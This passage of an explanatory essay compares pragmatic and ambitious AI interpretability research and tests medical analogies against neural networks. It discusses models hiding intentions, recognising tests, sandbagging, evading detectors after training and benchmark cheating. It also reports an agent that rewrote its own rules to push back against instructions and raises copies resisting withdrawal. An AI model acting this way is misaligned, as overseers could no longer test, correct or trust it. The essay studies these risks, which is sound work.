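A pragmatist can answer that researchers can repeat a proxy task on every new model, just as the navy could have run a trial of limes. This works if the new model fails the task visibly, but Gao is thinking of cases in which it might not. If a model is hiding its intentions, its behaviour may fit both an innocent and a sinister explanation, and more behavioural tests may not show which is right.

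Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values calculated from their explanation of it, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by interfering with everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. He admits that on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, every existing method scores "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and he wants them to adopt stricter ones as their methods improve.

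The admission shows that the field is far from its goal, but not that the goal is impossible. Gao also faces a version of the problem DeepMind had with autoencoders. When a method scores better on a weak measure, researchers still have to decide whether they understand the network better or have only become better at passing that test. Gao adds that researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, because these make their results look less impressive.

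### Sparse circuits

Gao's best evidence is his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread a concept across many units.

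The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one, fixing every other component at its average value. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model. Fixing only a circuit's components severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

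Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, which gives roughly

signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

The model closes two brackets if the signal is above a threshold, say 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list has a signal of 0.1 and a nested list has a signal of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's signal has fallen to 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a simple list.

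Although the threshold in this example is invented, models do make this mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, then tried some and found that it did. The full model made the same mistake as the isolated circuit, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This explanatory understanding meets a high standard because it let the researchers predict where a model that seemed to work would fail. It is also a small example of what Gao thinks the pragmatists are missing.

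The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day, which is quick compared with earlier work. Gao's team needed about half a dozen channels and neurons, while a well-known 2022 circuit, for a behaviour that Gao considers about as complex, had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left out the MLPs.

Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models because they are so inefficient to train and run. Nobody has worked out how to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them easy to interpret. The DeepMind team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for leading models. Gao hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

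His team has also begun training sparse models to match the activations of an existing model, so that researchers could study the sparse models instead. The results are preliminary, and these copies raise the same doubts as the replacement model for Haiku.

Gao concedes that components chosen at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. In its tests, people could interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. But a list of what each weight does may be no better than the notebook of true facts about the review network, because someone would still have to work out how the weights combine.

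### Whether anyone could understand a whole network

One reader who replied to Gao thought that no person could completely understand a model, because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone could hold in mind. Gao might answer that a person only needs to be able to look up the details relevant to a particular question. The reader responded that the person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong, which would require the rest of the detail.

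Gao could lower his aim again and ask only for good evidence, rather than proof, that nothing else interferes. The reader had once been more hopeful about getting such evidence but thought self-repair made it hard in practice, and wondered why anyone would still call such a modest aim ambitious. That may be unfair to Gao, whose team used its bracket circuit to predict a failure without explaining everything else in the model. However, the team could check that prediction by running the model, which wouldn't be enough to confirm that a model will never do something.

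Besides too much detail, another obstacle is that a network's behavior might depend on ideas that people couldn't understand however well someone explained them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these *alien concepts*. Ideas that are merely unfamiliar don't count, since a good explanation can make them understandable.

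Complete interpretability would fail if networks depended heavily on alien concepts, so its supporters have to assume what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for a system's behaviour, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some class of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They don't argue that either form is true, but they think a convincing argument against even the weak form should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

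It would be hard to tell an alien concept from one that nobody had described well yet. The networks that multiply numbers looked complicated until researchers put the numbers in a different order. A team that fails to understand a network learns that its current ideas are not enough, but it can't infer that humans are unable to find better ones.

ARC has a program read its explanations, so it doesn't have to assume that people can understand a model's concepts. DeepMind's approach relies on that assumption less than Gao's does, because a steering vector can work whether or not anyone understands the concept it changes. But auditing a model for a hidden objective still depends on the assumption, because the auditor hopes to find an objective that a person could recognise.

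### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

Some critics think DeepMind's compromise will be hard to sustain. Studying a model's activations takes more time and computing power than rewriting the prompt. If both methods are judged on the same task, work that doesn't beat prompting will be dropped, even if it reveals something about how the model works. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that scientists can rarely say in advance what a breakthrough will be good for; Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have justified their work by its practical uses within ten years.

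DeepMind's favourite example gives this criticism some support. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Their leader, Jack Lindsey, told the DeepMind team that objective tasks help him check a result at the end but don't help much during the research.

The Google DeepMind team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task that could confirm what they have found. It believes researchers already do too much undirected work because they enjoy it. Its work on autoencoders illustrates the risk, since it says it learned little in the first six months about whether they would do what it hoped.

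Judging research by proxy tasks need not exclude understanding, since a prediction can count as a proxy task. But it may lead researchers to stop too early. The first two explanations of how small networks combine shuffles would have passed most such tests. Wu and colleagues found what both had missed only by applying a stricter standard that had no practical use at the time.

### How Barez and colleagues weigh the two aims

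In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare pragmatic and ambitious interpretability with four other approaches and conclude that none of the six is best for every purpose.

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| When it is likely to make a difference | Short term | Long term |
| How well it scales to large models | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

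Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one to anyone who wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. The ambitious approach's high rating for robustness assumes that the research succeeds. They acknowledge that its results so far come mostly from small, controlled settings, so it can't yet give developers that guarantee.

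They warn that researchers who understand part of a model may become too confident in it. If a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70 per cent, so the team should report how much it examined. They also warn of the "complete understanding" trap, in which waiting to understand a model completely before releasing it could delay useful products and the lessons that come from using them. They suggest that partial understanding combined with other safeguards may be enough for ordinary services.

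Barez and colleagues would let developers release most models once the models meet carefully defined practical standards, with exceptions where the stakes are high. This is close to DeepMind's position, but it leaves the hardest decision, how much understanding is enough, to whoever sets the standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the right level of precision depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to steer a model needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee. As with Kelp's account of understanding, a developer who is allowed to choose the purpose can therefore also choose how little understanding is enough.

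## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

People on both sides of the argument about interpretability draw on medicine, because doctors have been deciding how much understanding is enough for far longer than AI developers have. London cites lithium to argue that careful trials can replace explanations. Others want to give AI developers the equivalent of a brain scan or a clinic. These comparisons rely on facts about bodies and diseases that doctors take for granted, some of which are not true of neural networks.

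### A scanner for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scanner. He wanted a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive people or a weakness to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning the model, treating it with further training, and scanning it again to check progress. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that a reliable scanner would exist within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive sooner.

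He is right that looking inside a model has an advantage over questioning it. He writes that questioning a model to detect deceit is like asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. The comparison with medicine also fits because a scanner can be useful long before anyone understands everything it shows. A radiologist can spot a tumour without knowing why its cells began to multiply.

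Radiologists know what a tumour looks like on a scan because surgeons and pathologists have examined the tissue of many patients after they were scanned. Interpretability researchers have few confirmed cases, so they create their own by planting faults in models. Amodei mentions an exercise in which Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company has since used models with planted faults to test its arguments that Claude is safe, though less extensively than it had intended.

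Anthropic uses interpretability much more than it used to. It first included interpretability tools in a model's safety report in September 2025, for Sonnet 4.5, and by October 2026 all its recent reports included evidence from them. It is less clear how many problems the tools catch. When Anthropic tested a method that describes activations in English, an agent without access to the training data found a planted motive in at most 15 per cent of attempts. With 2027 about to begin, that is a long way from detecting most problems.

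In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted its main effort away from fully understanding networks. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is that Claude and other systems have done real harm or tried to, for instance by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems, and someone has to find out why. The team's work is now closer to that of a doctor investigating a particular problem in a particular patient.

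### A clinic for models

Besides scanners, doctors need names for diseases and ways to treat them. In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jihoon Jeong, a computer scientist with a medical degree, argues that AI needs these other parts of medicine too. He compares today's interpretability research to the anatomy Andreas Vesalius published in 1543. Someone who knows only where the liver is can't recognise hepatitis, tell it from cirrhosis or treat either. Doctors took three more centuries to trace diseases to cells, and longer to develop systematic diagnosis and treatment.

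Jeong proposes named disorders for AI models, such as "Shell Drift Syndrome", with criteria for diagnosing them. He also sorts treatments by how invasive they are, starting with changing the prompt. Editing selected weights, as Meng and colleagues did to change where a model placed the Eiffel Tower, resembles a targeted drug, and retraining the whole model resembles chemotherapy. Jeong has working software for scanning models, but he admits that his account of treatment is "entirely theoretical".

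His best example is a change that no scan of the weights could have found. An AI agent kept a file describing its own personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The agent's human operator made only two of the changes, and the agent made the rest. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. Its weights stayed the same, so a developer who understood all of them on the first day would still have needed to keep watching the agent, as a doctor follows up a patient.

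*Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) draws a similar lesson from medicine, where a deep understanding of a disease does not automatically lead to a treatment, and an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee that treatment will work.

An engineer can read every value inside a neural network but has difficulty making sense of them. Jeong therefore overstates the similarity between medicine and AI in calling their relationship a "structural isomorphism" on the grounds that doctors and engineers both look after complex systems whose internal states they cannot directly perceive.

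*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) makes the more modest claim that medicine can suggest useful methods to AI researchers. It distinguishes analogies that support predictions from those that only suggest a way of working. Thomas Reid used the first kind in 1785, when he argued that other planets might have life because they resembled the Earth. The physicist George Gamow used the second kind when he treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to break, which gave biologists fruitful new methods. But Lord Kelvin's attempt to treat atoms as vortices led nowhere, apparently because atoms have an inner structure that methods for studying vortices cannot reach. We can therefore judge a method borrowed from medicine by checking whether its assumptions about patients are also true of networks.

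### Trials of something that keeps changing

Doctors can rely on old trials because human bodies change very slowly. Hearts work as they did in 1989, so cardiologists can still use the arrhythmia trial to identify which patients flecainide could kill.

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote criticises London's proposal to test medical AI as if it were a drug. Researchers often say that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary patients, provided the trial included people like them. Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute this, but thinks it is much less true of AI. A network may fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. During development, one network detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many photographs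 impossible to grade.

Ratti and Zuchowski would deal with this partly through better records. A drug is useful only with information about the dose, the patients it suits and the outcome to expect. They want a similar record for an AI system, covering its data and equipment, its intended users, its purpose and its accuracy for different groups. With such a record, the Thai hospital could have compared its lighting with that of the original photographs. But a list of differences does not show which ones matter. A network might work with a new brand of camera but fail in a dim room. To predict that, someone has to know what in the picture the network relies on.

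Grote's examples involve the same network in a new setting, but with chatbots the network soon changes too. The arrhythmia trial followed patients for ten months on average, while only about nine months separated Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 5. An intervention that works on one version may fail on an adjacent one. In peralice's experiment, the line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but made almost no difference to cheating by Fable 5.1.

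The closest parallel in medicine to a new version of a chatbot is an updated flu vaccine. The virus changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine most years, and regulators generally do not require a new trial to show that each update prevents illness. They can accept smaller checks because immunologists know which parts of the vaccine have changed, which have not, and roughly how the antibodies it produces protect people. Nobody yet understands the differences and similarities between two versions of a chatbot this well.

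Because models keep changing, anyone who wants to apply an old result to a new model needs more understanding, enough to know what caused the result and whether that cause is still present. A developer can avoid this by repeating the test on every version, which is often practical because thousands of test conversations may take only hours. For common faults that show up in such tests, retraining adds more testing but does not require much more understanding.

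### Faults without a healthy specimen

A doctor who suspects kidney disease can compare the patient's kidneys with healthy ones. The philosopher Christopher Boorse built an influential definition of disease on this kind of comparison in the 1970s. He begins with a *reference class*, such as women in their thirties. Within that class, the normal function of a part of the body is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. Someone has a disease if an internal state reduces a part's ability to perform its normal function below the typical level. Kidneys typically clean the blood, so a woman has kidney disease if hers clean it much less efficiently than those of other women her age. Boorse wanted biologists to be able to tell whether she has a disease without judging whether the condition is bad for her.

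This definition is very hard to apply to a network. All copies of Sonnet 4.5 have the same weights, so none can fall below the typical level for that model. Using all chatbots as the reference class is also a problem because they differ greatly in design, and if most of them flatter their users, the definition would count flattery as healthy. Boorse had a similar problem with tooth decay, which almost everyone gets, and he solved it by also counting limitations that the environment causes as disease. But a network's abilities all come from its training, so it had no earlier abilities for training to damage.

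If we replaced survival and reproduction with whatever training rewards, a circuit could perform its function well and still produce behavior we don't want. Its function would be its contribution to a high score. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers like flattery, the circuit that produces flattery is working as it should, so removing it would count as an injury, and a researcher looking for a damaged part would not find one.

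The network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk also worked as trained. Ratti and Zuchowski explain what went wrong by distinguishing what a device does from what people want to achieve with it. For example, an electric screwdriver turns screws, while its owner may want to hang a painting. The network predicted which patients would die given the care they already received, but the hospital wanted to know who needed that care. Ratti and Zuchowski think a record of where the data came from could have revealed the mismatch without anyone having to replace the network with a simpler one.

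They also discuss a system that seemed to use traces of microbes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in 32 types of cancer, with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. Other scientists then showed that much of the "microbial" DNA was human. The researchers had matched their samples against a database of microbes, and such databases contain many mislabelled human sequences. The system had learned the patterns in its data, so an explanation of its weights might have revealed nothing abnormal. People who knew the subject noticed the error because some of the microbes on the system's list normally live in extreme environments and had never been found in humans.

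Networks have no natural norm, so people have to set one. Anthropic scores Claude against its constitution, a published document that sets out how Claude should behave. Whether Jeong's agent had a disorder likewise depends on what its operator wanted. The agent wrote that it did not know whether its changes were "growth or drift".

Medicine has some cases like this. People probably evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and that taste can harm them now that sugar is cheap. A doctor trying to help a patient eat less sugar may find no damaged organ, so she needs to know how appetite normally works and how it responds to a modern diet.

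Neural networks have no natural norm, so researchers can't find undescribed faults by looking for differences from a healthy specimen. Finding these faults therefore takes more understanding than it does in medicine, because researchers have to work out when a normal mechanism will produce results that people would object to. But a developer who wants a model for one well-defined job may need less understanding than medicine requires, because she can check whether the model does the job without first working out what its parts are naturally for.

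### One disease and a whole system

A doctor can understand scurvy without understanding the ear, partly because bodies have fairly separate parts. *Neural networks and the human body*, an informal essay by an interpretability researcher who claims no knowledge of medicine, points out that membranes separate most organs and that organs have a clear internal structure. Anatomists therefore have natural places to divide the body. But a network's layers do not correspond neatly to tasks, and a single neuron may respond to both leaves and dice.

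Neurons may be more useful than this suggests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour also worked about as well as using trained methods. But finding a neuron that is useful for one purpose is much easier than finding boundaries that let a researcher ignore the rest of the network.

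The larger difference is that most patients who have an MRI scan have a complaint, so the radiologist knows roughly where to look and what for, while Amodei's check-up would look for anything that might be wrong with the model. It is more like the whole-body scans that some private clinics sell to healthy people. Radiologists do not generally recommend these for people without symptoms or special risks, partly because they reveal many harmless abnormalities that then need investigation.

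A broad check-up of a model would have the same problem. Suppose a developer tests for 200 kinds of fault, and each test independently gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of sound models. The chance that a sound model passes every test is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13 per cent

To let 98 per cent of sound models through, each test could give a false alarm only about once in 10,000 models.

False alarms do less harm in interpretability research than in medicine. A biopsy can injure a patient, but researchers can experiment on a copy of a model without damaging the original. Faults that no test covers are more worrying. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them at most.

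This difference does not affect someone repairing one known fault, who can stop once she understands it well enough to fix it and to check that the fix does no harm elsewhere. But the difference greatly raises the requirement for concluding that a model has no serious faults. Doctors hardly ever make such a claim about a patient. A clean bill of health means only that their tests found nothing, and they can be fairly comfortable with that because they know which diseases are common at the patient's age.

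### Patients who recognise the test

A model may behave differently because it is being tested, which is not true of a blood sample. Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still listed among its limitations that such recognition might be more common than the company believed.

Patients in a *blinded* medical trial do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. They do know that they are in a trial, which may lead them to look after themselves better or report fewer symptoms. But this should affect both groups about equally, so most of the effect cancels out when investigators compare them. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves outside tests cannot cancel out the effect of testing this way, because every model she compares is being tested, so she would have to hide the test itself.

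A developer can partly disguise a test from a model by replaying the start of a real conversation and letting the model continue. Because the text came from real use, nothing in it gives the test away, and no doctor can disguise a trial so well. But if the model does something that didn't happen in the original conversation, such as opening a different file, the developer has to invent the result. Replays also cover only situations that have already arisen.

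Another medical counterpart is *malingering*, which means faking or exaggerating an illness for some benefit. Psychologists who suspect someone of faking memory loss may show him 50 pictures, then pair each with a new one and ask which he saw. A person who remembered nothing would guess and get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 1 in 300, so a score that low suggests that he recognised the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones. The same reasoning would catch a model that hid its knowledge of weapons by giving too many wrong answers, but not one that hid it by answering at random.

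A model that conceals a tendency to misbehave is less like a typical patient than like a pilot who hides his depression to keep his licence. Doctors may still learn about the depression from his medical records or his family, because he does not control what either reveals. Activations could help developers for a similar reason, provided the model has not learned to disguise them.

When a model can recognise tests, developers need to understand more about it before they can rely on a good test result. They have to know whether the good behaviour depends on the model recognising the test. They cannot just allow a margin for worse behaviour in real use, because Hsu and Arnesen found that models sometimes behave worse in tests. This requires far less than understanding the whole network, since a researcher could learn what the model does when it fails to recognise a test without knowing how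 it writes poetry or adds numbers.

### Removing the sign and leaving the fault

Amodei's cycle of scanning and treatment makes sense for a tumour, because shrinking the tumour is by far the easiest way to make it look smaller on the scan. Training a network, however, adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces a penalty. If the penalty depends on a scan of the network, training may remove the fault or only change how it appears.

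Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models a company trains are deceptive, and a detector flags 90 per cent of these, or 180, with no false alarms. The company could throw the flagged models away, or it could train each one until the detector no longer flags it. Suppose this training cures half of them and teaches the other half to deceive in ways the detector misses.

| What the company does with flagged models | Models released | Deceptive models released | Share |
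|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Throws them away | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Trains them until they pass | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

In the last case, the detector gives every released model a clean result but is no longer useful as a check. The company would be over four times as likely to release a deceptive model as it would have been if it had discarded the flagged ones, and it would have no sign that anything was wrong.

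Research on *unlearning*, or training a model to forget something, gives some evidence that this can happen. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cyberattacks. One measure of success was whether the models did worse on a test of that information. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some seemed to work like a *backdoor*, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when certain kinds of input trigger it. These experiments were about knowledge rather than deceit, but someone who looked only at the test scores could have drawn the wrong conclusion in the same way.

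Drug resistance partly resembles what can happen when a network is trained to remove a problem. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, and the patient may feel better at first, but any resistant bacteria survive and multiply. Resistance spreads through competition among huge numbers of bacteria, whereas training changes a single network, but both processes can leave behind what the treatment fails to reach. The arrhythmia drugs are also comparable because they removed a warning sign without making patients safer.

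Doctors can limit resistance without understanding every bacterium. They treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium that survives one will probably die from another. They also reserve some antibiotics for infections that nothing else can treat. A developer could similarly keep one detector out of training and use it only for a final check, preferably one that relies on different evidence from the others. The check becomes less reliable each time the developer responds to an alarm with more training and runs it again, because this gradually selects models that pass it.

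Training a model not to show a sign of a fault means developers need to understand the model better, because someone has to find out why the sign disappeared. A developer who uses a detector only to reject models just needs to know how often it misses faults. She can estimate this by testing it on models with planted faults, as long as real faults are similar.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

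Doctors have learned a great deal from disasters. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories released polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed some of the children who received it. US officials withdrew the company's vaccine, tightened safety requirements and resumed vaccination. Medicine could learn this way because even a terrible mistake harmed a limited number of people, and others were left to investigate and correct it.

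AI developers have learned from mistakes too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that showed extreme flattery towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI traced the causes by informal analysis, then changed the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit for flattery or needed one. Potts, who supports interpretability research, was disappointed that it had played no part.

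Lindsey says his team now helps investigate incidents by looking for what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove its decision. This resembles an autopsy. If a failure is limited and people can recover from it, they don't need to understand a model as well before releasing it, because they can learn more afterwards.

Copies of a model can fail together. Patients differ, so a dangerous drug usually harms some people before others, and doctors may notice in time to protect the rest. A million copies of a chatbot have the same weights, so a fault triggered by a certain date or piece of news could appear in all of them on the same day.

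For the same reason, one copy cannot give a proper second opinion on another. Suppose that three doctors each miss a disease in 10 per cent of patients. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

of patients. If three copies of a model miss the same cases, all three will miss it in 10 per cent. Real doctors have read many of the same textbooks, so their mistakes are not entirely independent, and copies of a model may give different answers if they see different information. Still, adding copies provides much less protection than adding doctors.

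The Cutter vaccine is the closest medical case, because a manufacturing fault affected many doses at once. Officials could identify the manufacturer and withdraw its vaccine. A developer can withdraw a chatbot just as quickly, unless people have already downloaded the weights or the failure is that copies of the model act to prevent their withdrawal.

Developers cannot run a trial that includes a widespread and irreversible failure, so to prevent one they need more understanding in advance than doctors usually do. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as models take on higher-stakes work.

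### What is easier with a network

People who study networks have several advantages over medical researchers. Potts describes networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things. This is only partly right, because engineers do not choose what a network learns. But anyone who has a model's weights can read all of them without damaging anything, and Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

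Full access to a network's parameters is less useful if researchers cannot interpret them. ARC's researchers can read all 432 parameters of their sixteen-neuron network and still cannot explain it. Access does not reduce the understanding a safety claim requires, but it does mean that researchers cannot blame gaps in their explanation on missing measurements. A biologist's explanation may be incomplete because nobody has managed to measure some process. In a network, the missing part is somewhere in the weights or inputs, and researchers can keep testing their explanation until they find it.

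Interpretability researchers have a clearer advantage in being able to repeat an experiment exactly. About 37 more people died on encainide or flecainide than would have died on the placebo, but the investigators could not say which deaths the drugs had caused, because they could not see what would have happened to the same patients without the drugs. A researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without an ablation, and any difference comes from the ablation. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, and small rounding differences between computers can affect the output, but researchers can usually control for both.

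Researchers can also compare a model with an earlier version of it, whereas doctors have no complete copy of a patient from before the illness. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in the original version of a model with those in a version that had been trained further.

Researchers need less understanding to establish that an intervention works on particular inputs when they can repeat the experiment. A doctor with a small trial may use a plausible mechanism to support her conclusion, but a researcher who can run the same inputs twice hardly needs one. Repetition does not help with inputs she has not tried. The researcher who switched off the review network's third unit could have repeated her experiment a thousand times on the same film reviews without learning anything about star ratings.

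Finally, engineers can redesign a network to make it easier to understand, which doctors can't do with a human organ. Grote distinguishes two ways to do this. One is to use only simple models, such as a *decision tree*, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions. He doubts this is feasible for much of medicine, where the recent advances have come from deep networks. The other is to build understandable parts into a deep network. He discusses a system for reading mammograms that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues designed to reason from cases, as radiologists do. He thinks this more moderate approach is the most promising way to make medical AI less opaque.

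Gao and colleagues' sparse language models have a similar aim, but for now they are far too inefficient to replace ordinary ones. A redesign reduces how much researchers need to understand only if it removes mechanisms they would otherwise have to explain. If it just makes the same mechanisms easier to read, researchers still need to understand as much as before, but can do so with less effort.

Lower costs can be a reason to continue research. The hotel company was right not to pay £5,000 to have the review network examined, because the examination was worth at most £3,000 to it. If a better design cut the price to £2,000, the company should pay for the examination, even though the network's job and the danger have not changed.
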